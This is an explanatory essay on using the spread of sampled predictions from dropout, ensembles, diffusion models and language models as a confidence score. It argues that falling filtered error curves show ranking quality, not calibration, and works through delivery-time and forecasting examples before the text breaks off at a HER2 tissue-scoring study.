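# The spread of sampled predictions as a confidence score, and what confidence-filtered error curves show about calibration

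## Sampled predictions, confidence scores and calibration

Some machine-learning models stay partly random while they make predictions, so repeated runs on the same input give different answers. Running such a model several times on one input is called stochastic inference. Many researchers use the spread of the answers as a confidence score, treating a prediction as more reliable when the spread is narrower. They often discard the predictions with wide spreads, show that the remaining ones have smaller errors, and report that the model is "well calibrated". Calibration has an exact statistical meaning, developed for weather forecasts long before anyone applied the word to neural networks.

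Suppose a model predicts how long a delivery will take. A dispatcher runs it 20 times on one order, and the outputs have a mean of 42 minutes and a standard deviation of 3 minutes. The mean is the prediction, and the standard deviation, s, is the spread. The dispatcher can turn the spread into a confidence score, such as 1/s, which is high when the samples agree. The dispatcher can also read the spread as a stated uncertainty, "42 minutes, give or take 3", which is a claim about how far the true delivery time is likely to be from 42 minutes. The calculation doesn't guarantee that claim, because it uses only the model's outputs and not the actual delivery time.

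*Robust quantum dots charge autotuning using neural network uncertainty* (2024) uses nearly the same method. Its neural network was meant to help tune quantum dots, tiny semiconductor devices that trap electrons. The researchers ran the network 10 times on each input, drawing new parameters for every run, and used a normalised standard deviation of the 10 outputs as the confidence score. They treated answers that scored below a chosen threshold as unreliable. Some earlier evidence for the idea comes from *Learning for Single-Shot Confidence Calibration in Deep Neural Networks through Stochastic Inferences* (2018), which reports that the accuracy of a prediction correlates strongly with the variance across repeated runs, at least when the randomness comes from switching off random parts of the network.

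### Order and size

How far should the dispatcher trust the 42 minutes? There are two separate things to ask about the 3 that came with it.

Ranking quality is how well a confidence score puts predictions with small errors ahead of predictions with large errors. Suppose the model gives one delivery a spread of 3 minutes and another a spread of 6. If the score ranks well, the prediction with the smaller spread should tend to have the smaller error. A single pair of deliveries can't show whether this holds, because a doubtful prediction sometimes turns out right by luck, but a few thousand pairs can. Forecasting researchers use the words "discrimination" and "resolution" for roughly the same property.

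The other concerns the size of the errors. A model is calibrated if its stated uncertainty matches the errors observed at each level of uncertainty. Across all the deliveries for which it gave an uncertainty of 3 minutes, for example, its predictions should be off by about 3 minutes.

Which of these matters depends on the job. A dispatcher who has time to check a tenth of the orders by hand needs to know only which tenth to check, but one who promises each customer a time window needs to know how wide to make it. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (Pernot, 2023) makes the same distinction in chemistry, where using uncertainty to flag unreliable predictions requires less calibration than using it to say something about a particular molecule. Some software also needs the size of the uncertainty. For example, a Kalman filter, the standard algorithm for tracking a moving object,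 weights each new position estimate against the old ones according to its variance, so a wrong variance gives the new estimate the wrong weight.

Researchers can measure ranking and calibration separately. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tests models that give a probability that a piece of generated text contains a fabrication. It uses one statistic for how well the probabilities rank fabricated responses above sound ones, and another for the gap between stated confidence and the share of decisions that were correct.

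### What calibration requires

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, calls a forecaster's probabilities well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. For a model that attaches a confidence to its answers, this means that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. A plot of observed frequency against stated probability should then follow the diagonal. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, describe a well-calibrated forecaster as one whose predictions can be taken at face value. They also discuss a much weaker property, semi-calibration, which allows the curve to lie anywhere on the plot as long as the observed frequency never falls as the stated probability rises.

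Intervals work the same way. If a forecaster issues 75% intervals for tomorrow's temperature, then 75% of them should contain the temperature that arrives.

A standard deviation needs its own definition, because a delivery time is neither right nor wrong but off by some amount. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, replaced the chance of a mistake with the expected squared error. Write ŷ for the prediction, y for the true value and u for the stated standard deviation. The model is calibrated if, for every value of u that it gives,

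E[(ŷ − y)² | u] = u².

All the predictions with stated uncertainty u should together have a root-mean-square error of u, where the root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error. For the deliveries with a stated uncertainty of 3 minutes it should be 3 minutes, and for those with 6 minutes it should be 6.

Individual errors can still differ from 3 minutes when the model is calibrated. If they follow a bell curve, about a third will exceed 3 minutes and about one in twenty will exceed 6. Pernot points out that a small stated uncertainty should come with a small error, but a small error can also occur with a large stated uncertainty. Checking whether stated uncertainties are the right size therefore requires a group of predictions. Since a model rarely gives the same u twice, analysts sort predictions by u, divide them into bins and compare the stated uncertainty with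 the observed error in each bin.

### Right on average

Average calibration is an easier test to pass. It requires only that stated uncertainty match observed errors over the whole test set, so that the mean squared error equals the mean of u². Calibration at every level implies average calibration, but not the reverse, because overstated uncertainty in one place can cancel understated uncertainty in another.

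Suppose the model gives an uncertainty of 1 minute for half the orders and 3 minutes for the other half, while the root-mean-square error is 2.24 minutes in both halves. The mean squared error is 5, and the mean squared uncertainty is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. Because the two averages match, the test set passes a check that compares them, even though every uncertainty is wrong.

A stricter version divides each error by its own uncertainty, u, to get a z-score. If the uncertainties are the right size on average, the mean square of the z-scores should be 1. In the example it is about 2.8, which reveals a problem that doesn't show in the plain averages. Pernot compares the two checks on 5,000 simulated predictions whose uncertainties are correct by construction. After he shuffled the uncertainties randomly among the predictions, the ratio of error variance to mean squared uncertainty was still 0.98, close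 to the ideal of 1, but the variance of the z-scores was 53.8.

But z-scores can also miss problems. In another of Pernot's simulations, the stated uncertainties are nearly the same for every prediction, varying randomly by about 10%, and this variation is unrelated to the errors. Both statistics still look fine, at 0.97 and 1.02.

Levi and colleagues found a more extreme case for intervals. They constructed a forecaster whose predictive distributions are wide or narrow at random, independently of the input and the outcome. They proved that, across the whole data set, the outcomes still fall below each stated percentile exactly as often as they should. Someone who checked only these pooled percentages would call the forecaster perfectly calibrated, even though its uncertainties are noise.

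### Two forecasters

Ranking quality and calibration can come apart completely. Take a town where it rains on 30% of days, and two people who forecast rain there:

- Ana says 60% before every day on which it rains and 40% before every day on which it stays dry.
- Ben says 30% every day.

Ana ranks the days perfectly, since she gives every wet day a higher chance of rain than every dry day. But she is badly miscalibrated, because it rains after all of her 60% forecasts and none of her 40% forecasts. Ben is calibrated, since it rains on 30% of the days he gives a 30% chance, but his forecasts don't rank the days at all.

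Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. The example of Ana comes from Tetlock (2015), *Edge Master Class 2015*, a forecasting seminar at which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described a forecaster who gives .6 to everything that happens and .4 to everything that does not. In the published transcript, Kahneman calls this forecaster's calibration perfect and the discrimination miserable, which is the wrong way round. Tetlock replies with a different example, someone whose .6 forecasts come true 60% of the time and whose .4 forecasts come true 40% of the time. Kahneman's labels fit that person, who is calibrated but discriminates poorly. The two properties get mixed up in papers about neural networks too.

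Dawid cites forecasters like Ben, who always predict the base rate, as a reason why good calibration alone does not make forecasts good, and DeGroot and Fienberg call such a forecaster "well-calibrated but clearly useless". The equivalent among models that output a standard deviation is a model that gives every prediction the same u, equal to the root-mean-square error over the whole population. Levi and colleagues note that such a model has a calibration error of zero and that its u does not help identify which predictions are less reliable.

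Statisticians also look at sharpness, partly because of what Ben lacks. Sharpness is how narrow the stated uncertainties are, whether or not they are right. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) illustrates this with a simulated weather record. Each day a number μ, representing the state of the atmosphere, is drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 1. The day's outcome is then drawn from a bell curve centred on μ, also with standard deviation 1. An ideal forecaster sees μ and issues that second curve. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and issues the long-run distribution every day, a curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 1.41. Over 10,000 simulated days, outcomes fell below both forecasters' stated percentiles about as often as they should. But the ideal forecaster's intervals are 29% narrower, and any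 user would prefer them.

Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. The calibration condition matters because sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the outcomes. The dispatcher can compute sharpness before the van leaves, and a spread of 3 minutes is equally sharp whether the delivery takes 42 minutes or 90.

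### From falling error to "well calibrated"

To show that a confidence score works, researchers usually keep only the predictions whose score passes a threshold, compute the error on those, and raise the threshold step by step. The resulting plot is a filtered curve. *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (Potts, Hackney and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical result for a model that predicts nitrogen-oxide emissions. The model's mean absolute error is 0.202 over all predictions and 0.070 over the most confident 10%. For classifiers, the curve shows accuracy, so it rises instead of falling. *MedJev* (2026), on medical images, reports 62.33% accuracy over all cases and 92.67% over the most confident 14.4%.

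Authors differ in what they conclude from such results. In their abstract, Potts and colleagues claim only that confidence is "meaningfully related to prediction error". *MedJev* includes a separate plot of accuracy against stated confidence, with a calibration error of 6.18%, so readers don't have to infer calibration from the filtered curve.

Other papers go further and describe the relationship between confidence and error as calibration. *Reliability-aware short-term roll prediction for unmanned surface vehicles via multi-task learning* (2026) describes a model that predicts how far a small crewless ship will roll. A classifier inside the model, rather than repeated runs, gives each prediction a confidence between 0 and 1. Confidence was higher where errors were lower, which the paper took as "demonstrating a well-calibrated and interpretable confidence assessment mechanism". The paper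 also sorts the predictions into ten confidence bins, plots mean absolute error against mean confidence, and calls the falling line a calibration curve. (Elsewhere it does compare stated with observed frequencies, and its 80% intervals contained 81.5% of the true values.) *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a model of how single cells respond to interventions, also has "calibration curves" that plot accuracy against confidence, each summarized by a rank correlation.

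In these cases, and in many papers that use the spread of sampled outputs as the score, the model is judged to be well calibrated because the error of the retained predictions falls as the confidence threshold rises. In the terms defined above, the premise is that predictions with higher scores tend to have smaller errors, and the conclusion is that the root-mean-square error is u at every stated uncertainty u.

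## Where the spread comes from and what it leaves out

The dispatcher's 20 runs gave different answers because something changed between them. What changed depends on how the samples were produced. There are four common methods, and a spread of 3 minutes measures a different quantity under each.

### Dropout left on

Dropout began as a technique for training neural networks. It switches off a random subset of units at each training step so that no unit depends too heavily on particular others. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, so the network gives one answer per input. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. They run the same input through the network several times, switching off a new random set of units each time, and include the variance of the outputs in their estimate of uncertainty.

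The method works on networks already trained with dropout, without extra training. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) attributes its appeal to this simplicity. Engineers still use it to represent what a trained network has not learned from limited data, as in *Variational LSTM with Augmented Inputs* (2026).

Only the set of silenced units varies between runs, while the input and the learned weights stay fixed. The standard deviation therefore measures how much the output changes when random parts of the network are silenced. A prediction that relies on many redundant units will barely change, while one that depends on a few will vary widely. Predictions that vary more may plausibly be less reliable, but the way the spread is calculated doesn't guarantee it.

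### Separately trained networks

The dispatcher could instead train an ensemble, which is a set of networks, say 20, that start from different random weights, and get a prediction from each. Bagging adds further variation by training each network on its own resampled copy of the data, in which some deliveries appear twice and others not at all. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer) describes the general approach as training each model on a perturbed version of the data and using the resulting distribution to approximate uncertainty.

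The input, the network design and the original data set stay fixed here, so the standard deviation measures how much the prediction depends on randomness in training. With bagging, this includes which examples each network was trained on.

Networks trained from different random starts tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where they are scarce. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted networks to points from a known curve after removing all the points in the middle. When they pooled networks with different random starts, the spread of predictions widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The disadvantage is that 20 samples require 20 rounds of training.

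### Repeated draws from a diffusion model

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, can also predict quantities. Training adds increasing amounts of random noise to the correct output and teaches the network to remove it. To make a prediction, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the input. Different starting noise leads to a different output. *Zero-Shot Uncertainty Quantification using Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Shu and Barati Farimani, 2024) also describes samplers that add fresh noise at each step.

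The weights and the input stay fixed throughout, so the standard deviation measures the width of the output distribution that this one model has learned for this input.

In *DiffSF*, Zhang, Wandt and colleagues (2024) found that such a spread can track error well. Their model estimates scene flow, the distance and direction that each point in a three-dimensional scan moves before the next scan. They made 20 predictions per input from different starting noise and measured the spread as the standard deviation at each point. When they grouped the points by size of error, the average spread rose almost linearly from group to group.

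They also used the spread to find outliers, points whose predicted movement was wrong by more than 30 centimetres. They set the threshold so that the share of outliers flagged equalled the share of flagged points that were outliers, and both were about 55%. Even under a broader definition of outlier, the model's outliers made up less than 6% of the points in this data set, so flagging at random would have done far worse.

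This is good evidence of ranking quality, but it doesn't establish the size of the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues plotted the average spread among points with a given error, but checking calibration requires the average error among points with a given spread. A nearly straight line on their plot could also have any slope. They call the spread epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty from the model's lack of knowledge. But the weights are the same for every draw, so the draws can't show what a differently trained model would have predicted.

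### Repeated answers from a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates with probabilities attached. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so repeated answers should be identical, while at higher temperatures they can differ. Because the weights and the prompt stay fixed, the standard deviation of numerical answers measures the width of the model's own distribution at the chosen temperature.

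Repeated sampling also makes "how likely is it to be right?" ambiguous. Yang, Wu and colleagues (*On Calibration of Large Language Models*, 2026) distinguish the correctness of one response from the query's expected accuracy, which is the share of all possible responses that would be correct. They found that queries with a wrong sampled answer had expected accuracies anywhere from 0 to 1.

Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, had language models repeatedly score texts from 0 to 100 on qualities such as politeness and formality, at a temperature of 1.0. They then found the window containing the most sampled scores, rather than computing a standard deviation. The window was twice as wide as the error they would tolerate. The confidence was the share of samples inside the window, and the final score was the mean of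 those samples. A score counted as correct if it fell within the tolerance, for example 10 points, of the human rating.

Across eight models, the average gap between this confidence and the share of correct scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.65. GPT-5-mini had the largest gap, which fell to 0.47 when the researchers asked the model to state its confidence instead. The samples matched each other far more often than they matched the human raters' scores.

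### The noise that the spread leaves out

Delivery times vary even when the order, the route and the hour are the same. A rule called the law of total variance separates this variation from disagreement among the sampled predictions. Write x for the input, y for the outcome, and θ for whatever changes between runs, such as the set of silenced units or the random start of training. Then

Var(y | x) = E_θ[Var(y | x, θ)] + Var_θ(E[y | x, θ]).

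The term E_θ[Var(y | x, θ)] is observation noise, which is how much outcomes vary around a single run's prediction. The term Var_θ(E[y | x, θ]) is the variance of the predicted means across runs, which is the spread squared. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) uses a decomposition of this kind, with the usual names for the parts: aleatoric for the noise and epistemic for the disagreement between runs.

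In ordinary regression, each dropout run or ensemble member outputs a single number, its predicted mean. The standard deviation of those numbers measures how much the runs or members disagree, but does not include the noise in the data.

Suppose traffic and slow lifts give delivery times on one route a standard deviation of 3 minutes, while the predicted means have a standard deviation of 1 minute across runs. The total variance is 9 + 1 = 10, so the total standard deviation is 3.16 minutes. A dispatcher who used only the spread of the predictions would report an uncertainty of 1 minute, about a third of the total. More training data could make the mismatch worse by shrinking the spread. If the spread fell to 0.1 minutes, the total would still be 3.00 minutes, 30 times as large.

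Gal and Ghahramani did not make this omission. Their predictive variance is the sample variance of the runs plus a noise term, 1/τ, where

τ = pl²/(2Nλ).

Here p is the probability of keeping a unit, l is a length-scale that expresses how smooth the function is expected to be, N is the number of training examples, and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The noise term is the same for every input and comes from the training settings rather than the observed errors. The standard deviation of the runs does not include it.

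Other methods handle noise differently. In Deep Ensembles, as Shu and Barati Farimani describe them, each network outputs a variance as well as a mean. A diffusion model can learn the noise directly. If its training examples include deliveries that took different times under the same conditions, its draws should vary in the same way. But a language model asked how long a delivery will take may give the same best guess every time, however much delivery times vary.

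### Errors that all the samples share

Suppose a bridge closes and every delivery takes 10 minutes longer. The 20 runs still centre on 42 minutes with a spread of 3, but deliveries now take about 52. The software computes the standard deviation from each sample's distance to the samples' mean, so an error common to all of them cancels out.

Training an ensemble on resampled data doesn't necessarily make its members disagree where they lack evidence. Osband and colleagues consider a system that learns by trial and error and has so far received no rewards. Every resampled copy of its experience contains only zero rewards, so the members may all learn to predict zero everywhere and agree completely, even about places the system has never visited.

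Shared errors also arise when the model is too simple for its subject. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) distinguish uncertainty about a model's parameters from model discrepancy, the error that remains because no setting of those parameters matches the real world. Sampling different parameters can reveal only the parameter uncertainty. Similarly, when a language model repeats the same wrong answer across samples, their spread doesn't reveal the error.

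### When the spread equals the expected error

Imagine running the model so many times that its average output settles at a value m. Let d be the root-mean-square distance between the actual outcome and m. Noise and shared errors both contribute to d. If the dispatcher uses the mean of n independent samples as the prediction, its expected squared error is

s²/n + d².

As n grows, s²/n approaches zero and the error approaches d. The spread therefore matches the size of the error only if d happens to equal s.

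The two are equal if the truth behaves like one more draw from the distribution that produced the samples. The outcome then varies around m by s, as each sample does, and the expected squared error is s² + s²/n, or s²(1 + 1/n). With 20 runs and a spread of 3 minutes, that is 9 × 1.05 = 9.45, which gives a root-mean-square error of 3.07 minutes, very close to the dispatcher's "give or take 3".

Shu and Barati Farimani's results allow a rough check of the condition. They drew 16 samples from each of three diffusion models of physical systems and compared the error of a typical single sample with the error of the samples' mean. A single sample has an expected squared error of s² + d². If the truth were one more draw, averaging 16 samples should multiply the root-mean-square error by √(1.0625/2), or about 0.73.

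- For ACDM, which predicts turbulent flow one time step after another, the error fell from 0.552 to 0.397, a factor of 0.72. That implies that d is about equal to s.
- For PDE-Refiner, which also predicts step by step, the factor was 0.83, and d comes out at about 1.4 times s.
- For PI-DFS, which turns a coarse picture of a flow into a detailed one, averaging barely helped. The factor was 0.97, which puts d at about 4 times s.

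These ratios are approximate because they are estimated from averaged relative errors. Shu and Barati Farimani report correlations close to 1 between the variance of the samples and the prediction error, which they take as support for using the variance to judge reliability. Their correlations compare averages at successive time steps, so they show that spread and error rise and fall together over a simulation. They do not show that the spread can be used to identify bad predictions within a time step. In PI-DFS, the typical error was still about four times the spread.

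### Two dials

Users choose the dropout rate and the temperature, and both affect the spread. Suppose a language model gives a delivery time as a single token, with a probability of 80% for 42 minutes and 10% each for 32 and 52. At a temperature of 1, the standard deviation of its answers is 4.5 minutes. Changing the temperature raises each probability to the power of 1 over the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The standard deviation falls to 1.7 minutes at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 6.4 at a temperature of 2. The average answer stays at 42, and the actual delivery times don't change.

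Luna, Luna and Figueiredo, in *Characterizing Monte Carlo Dropout to Quantify Uncertainty in Trained Neural Networks*, tested the dropout rate on California Housing, a standard data set for predicting house prices. They trained one network on 17,000 examples with half its units switched off at each step. Without retraining the network, they varied the dropout rate at inference from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested it on 3,000 other examples. They published details for four of those examples, with 100 runs per prediction. The table gives each spread in thousands of dollars and the number of 95% intervals (the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations) that contained the true value.

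| Dropout rate at inference | House worth $39,800 | First house worth $178,000 | Second house worth $178,000 | House worth $500,000 | Intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24.6 | 9.6 | 8.4 | 28.9 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.2 | 34.6 | 14.4 | 13.2 | 40.3 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.5 | 46.7 | 33.3 | 32.1 | 65.2 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.7 | 67.4 | 61.7 | 57.2 | 128 | 4 of 4 |
| 0.8 | 73.7 | 120 | 101 | 156 | 4 of 4 |

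For the two houses worth $178,000, the spread grew about twelvefold as the dropout rate rose from 0.1 to 0.8. Across the whole test set, the average spread and the share of intervals containing the true value both rose with the dropout rate, and at high rates nearly every interval contained it. The root-mean-square error, however, was lowest at rates of about 0.4 to 0.6, near the training rate, and at high rates it was higher than with dropout switched off.

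Changing the rate can change how the spreads rank the houses, as well as how large the spreads are. At a rate of 0.1, the errors were about $141,000, $67,000, $57,000 and $290,000, in the order of the table's columns. The spreads rank those errors perfectly, but no interval contains the true value. At 0.8 every interval contains the true value, but the house worth $39,800 now has the smallest spread and the second-largest error, about $132,000. Four houses are far too few to establish a pattern, but they show that improving the size of the spreads can make their ranking worse.

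*Uncertainty Quality*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, reports a result that seems to conflict with this. Networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 had almost the same uncertainty once training had converged. But each network was trained at its own rate, so its weights could adapt, whereas Luna and colleagues changed the rate after training, when the weights could no longer adapt.

### Are dropout samples Bayesian?

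Bayesian statistics offers one argument for expecting the truth to behave like one more draw. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a distribution over the functions that seem plausible before seeing any data, and updates it on the data to get a posterior. If the prior and the model are right, the true function is like one more draw from the posterior, so the spread of posterior samples has a justified size, although observation noise must still be added. Researchers dispute whether dropout samples come from anything close to a posterior.

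Gal and Ghahramani show that training with dropout in effect minimises a measure of mismatch between the distribution of thinned networks and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model of functions. They say the result holds for networks of any depth. In one experiment, they trained networks on atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa and asked for predictions far outside the data. An ordinary network gave a senseless value with no sign of uncertainty. With dropout left on, the prediction was still senseless, but the sampled predictions were widely spread. They also report better scores than earlier approximate Bayesian methods on a measure that accounts for both the prediction and its uncertainty.

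Osband and colleagues object that the dropout distribution doesn't narrow as evidence accumulates. They prove that duplicating every training example leaves it unchanged, whereas a posterior that treats the copies as new observations should narrow. Their lemma, which they call "somewhat contrived", holds the penalty on large weights fixed, while Gal and Ghahramani's formula for τ ties that penalty to the number of examples. Still, adjusting the penalty would change only the weights. The dropout rate would stay where the user set it, unless the user adopted a later method that learns the rate from data.

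Le Folgoc and colleagues go further and call the method essentially non-Bayesian. In their analysis, dropout switches individual weights on and off, so a model with ten weights has only 1,024 possible versions. In their example none of these was the true model, which therefore had a probability of zero. But a finite set of versions can still have the right variance, which is what a user of the spread needs. Their more serious objection is that the user picks the probability of dropping a weight and the data never update it. If the user chooses to keep every weight, the distribution collapses to a single model with no spread.

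Ghahramani also co-authored a critique of the theory. In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) found that the mismatch between the dropout distribution and the true posterior, which dropout training is supposed to minimise, is not well defined because the two are incompatible kinds of distribution. They proposed a replacement measure under which part of the argument still holds.

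Djupskås and colleagues tested the claim directly by comparing dropout with two other methods on their curve with no training data in the middle. One was a Gaussian process, and the other was a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled by a slower, more accurate method. Both gave wider intervals in the gap, but the dropout spread stayed roughly constant, whether they trained on 15, 50 or 150 points. In a two-dimensional version with a hole in the data, the dropout spread was again flat, although the errors inside the hole were large.

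This is hard to reconcile with the Mauna Loa result, but the experiments differ in several ways. Djupskås and colleagues used small networks on the curve, with two hidden layers of 32 units, while Gal and Ghahramani used four or five layers of 1,024. *Uncertainty Quality* also reports that the spread grew far from the data with one common type of unit and stayed bounded with another, so users can't assume that it will keep growing.

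The two sides disagree less about the size of the spread than the dispute suggests. In a test with missing stretches of solar data, *Uncertainty Quality* found that the dropout spread widened over the gaps but considerably understated the uncertainty. It warns that all methods in this family will understate uncertainty unless the true posterior is among the distributions they can represent. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* repeats Fort and colleagues' explanation that these approximations explore the neighbourhood of a single solution, while a large network has many different solutions that fit the data. Separately trained networks can land on different solutions, which may be why pooling them restored the wide spread in the gap. Djupskås and colleagues caution against treating dropout's spread as a measure of the model's ignorance without checking it against data,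 though they don't reject dropout outright.

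## One over the standard deviation as a confidence score

Turning the outputs for one input into a confidence score takes a single division. The reciprocal-spread score is

c = 1/s.

A delivery with a spread of 3 minutes scores 0.33 and one with a spread of 6 minutes scores 0.17.

Researchers also use several scores related to 1/s. One is its square, 1/s², which statisticians call the precision. Some researchers divide the output by s, so a prediction of 42 minutes with a standard deviation of 3 minutes scores 14. For outputs between 0 and 1, such as probabilities, s is at most about 0.5, so 1 − 2s ranges from roughly 0 to 1. *Robust quantum dots charge autotuning using neural network uncertainty* uses 1 − 2s.

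### Which versions keep the order

1/s, 1/s² and 1 − 2s all increase as the spread s decreases, so they rank inputs in the same order, from smallest spread to largest. A dispatcher who keeps the most confident tenth of orders will therefore keep the same ones whichever formula the software uses.

Statistics that measure ranking quality are also the same for these scores. A common one is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. As *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves it unchanged.

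Dividing the output by the spread can change how predictions rank. A predicted delivery time of 20 minutes with a spread of 2 minutes has a reciprocal-spread score of 0.5, and one of 60 minutes with a spread of 4 has a score of 0.25, so the shorter delivery ranks first. Their ratios are 10 and 15, so the ratio ranks the longer delivery first. The ratio suits a user who cares about percentage errors, but a customer waiting for a delivery cares about the error in minutes. The ratio also depends on where the scale's zero is. A forecast of 20°C with a spread of 2°C has a ratio of 10, but the same forecast in Fahrenheit, 68°F with a spread of 3.6°F, has a ratio of about 19.

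The precision, 1/s², can be used to weight estimates against each other, as a Kalman filter does. An estimate with half the standard deviation of another gets four times the weight. This weighting assumes that the spreads are at least proportional to the errors, which is a stronger assumption than ranking requires, since ranking uses only the order of the spreads.

### What "confidence 5" means

A score of 1/s has the inverse of the target's units. A spread of 3 minutes gives 0.33 per minute, and the same spread written as 0.05 hours gives 20 per hour. If software prints "confidence: 20" without the unit, the reader can't tell how large the spread is.

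The score also grows without bound as the outputs converge and s approaches zero, and it is undefined if they are identical. Identical outputs can easily occur when outputs are rounded. Five runs of the language model that answers "42 minutes" 80% of the time will all give 42 about a third of the time, although the true standard deviation of its answers is 4.5 minutes. Adding a small constant to s avoids dividing by zero, but the constant then determines the highest possible score, which is 1,000 if the constant is 0.001 and 100 if it is 0.01.

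The score 1/s is not a probability either, so it can't be checked the way a dispatcher could check "80% of these orders will arrive within the window" by counting arrivals. A score of 5 doesn't specify how often the prediction will be wrong, or by how much, unless a rule links scores to errors. One possible rule is that predictions with a score of c should have a root-mean-square error of 1/c, which turns the score back into a stated uncertainty that can be tested against data.

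Bounded scores are easier to mistake for probabilities. The table gives four scores computed from the same spread when outputs are between 0 and 1.

| Spread s | 1/s | 1/s² | 1 − 2s | 1 − 4s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 400 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 25 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 0.40 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

A spread of 0.20 becomes "60% confidence" under one formula and "84% confidence" under another. At most one of these can be the probability that the answer is correct, and neither formula uses the correct answers.

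### Luck in small samples

So far s has been the standard deviation of whatever runs the dispatcher happened to make. Another 20 runs on the same order would give a slightly different s. Let σ be the standard deviation that an unlimited number of runs would reveal. If the n outputs are independent draws from a bell curve, the average value of 1/s is

E[1/s] = (1/σ) · √((n − 1)/2) · Γ((n − 2)/2) / Γ((n − 1)/2).

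Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. The formula follows because (n − 1)s²/σ² has a chi-squared distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squared draws from a standard normal distribution.

The reciprocal of this expression is a familiar correction in statistics. Dividing the difference between two group means by a sample standard deviation gives a result that is too large on average, so researchers multiply it by a factor that removes the excess. *Improved Approximations of Hedges' g* (Xue, 2020) gives the exact factor and the usual approximation, which is 1 − 3/(4n − 5) for n draws from one group. With five runs the approximation is 0.8, so the average of 1/s is about 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the true 1/σ.

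Squaring 1/s increases the excess. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2025) derives the average reciprocal of a chi-squared variable, which implies that the average of 1/s² is (n − 1)/(n − 3) times the true precision, or twice the true value with five runs.

The table gives each average as a multiple of its true value. The last column gives the multiple that a tenth of inputs reach or exceed.

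| Runs per input | Average s | Average 1/s | Average 1/s² | 1/s in the luckiest tenth, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | infinite | infinite | 7.96 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 1.77 | infinite | 3.08 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 1.09 | 1.29 | 1.47 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 1.28 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.21 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.06 |

With two runs, the outputs are nearly equal often enough to make the average of 1/s infinite, and no multiplier can correct that. If a dispatcher averaged the scores of more and more orders, the average would never settle, because occasional near-ties would keep pushing it up. *Standardized Descriptive Index for Measuring Deviation and Uncertainty in Psychometric Indicators* (2025) applies the approximate correction to a mean divided by a standard deviation and shows that the correction is zero at n = 2, which makes the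 score zero too.

If every input gets five runs, the average excess doesn't affect the ranking, because correcting it multiplies every score by the same number. Chance errors in individual scores can change the order, however. With five runs, one input in ten has a score at least 1.94 times its true value, and these inputs tend to rank near the top.

Suppose every order has a true spread of 3 minutes, so the spread gives no reason to trust one prediction more than another. The dispatcher makes five runs on each order and keeps the 10% with the smallest sample spreads. *Any Regulation of Risk Increases Risk* (2010) gives a formula for the average sample standard deviation in a group selected this way, which here is 0.40σ, or 1.2 minutes. This apparent confidence comes entirely from the selection, so if the dispatcher made five fresh runs on each of the same orders, their spreads would average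 2.8 minutes.

Real orders differ in their true spread, so the ranking mixes real differences with luck. If one order has a true spread of 3 minutes and another has 6, five runs on each will give the second order the smaller measured spread about 10% of the time. More runs reduce this error, and with 20 on each it happens about once in 500 comparisons. Bounded scores such as 1 − 2s can't become infinite, but they rank inputs in the same order as 1/s, so inputs whose measured spread is small by chance still rank too high.

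### A score for breast-cancer tissue

*Automated HER2 Scoring with Uncertainty Quantification Using Lensfree Holography and Deep Learning* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a score of this kind, with enough runs that sampling luck matters little. HER2 is a protein whose level helps doctors choose a treatment for breast cancer. Pathologists stain a tissue sample and grade it 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+. Shen and colleagues built a cheap lensless scanner and trained neural networks to grade samples from its images.

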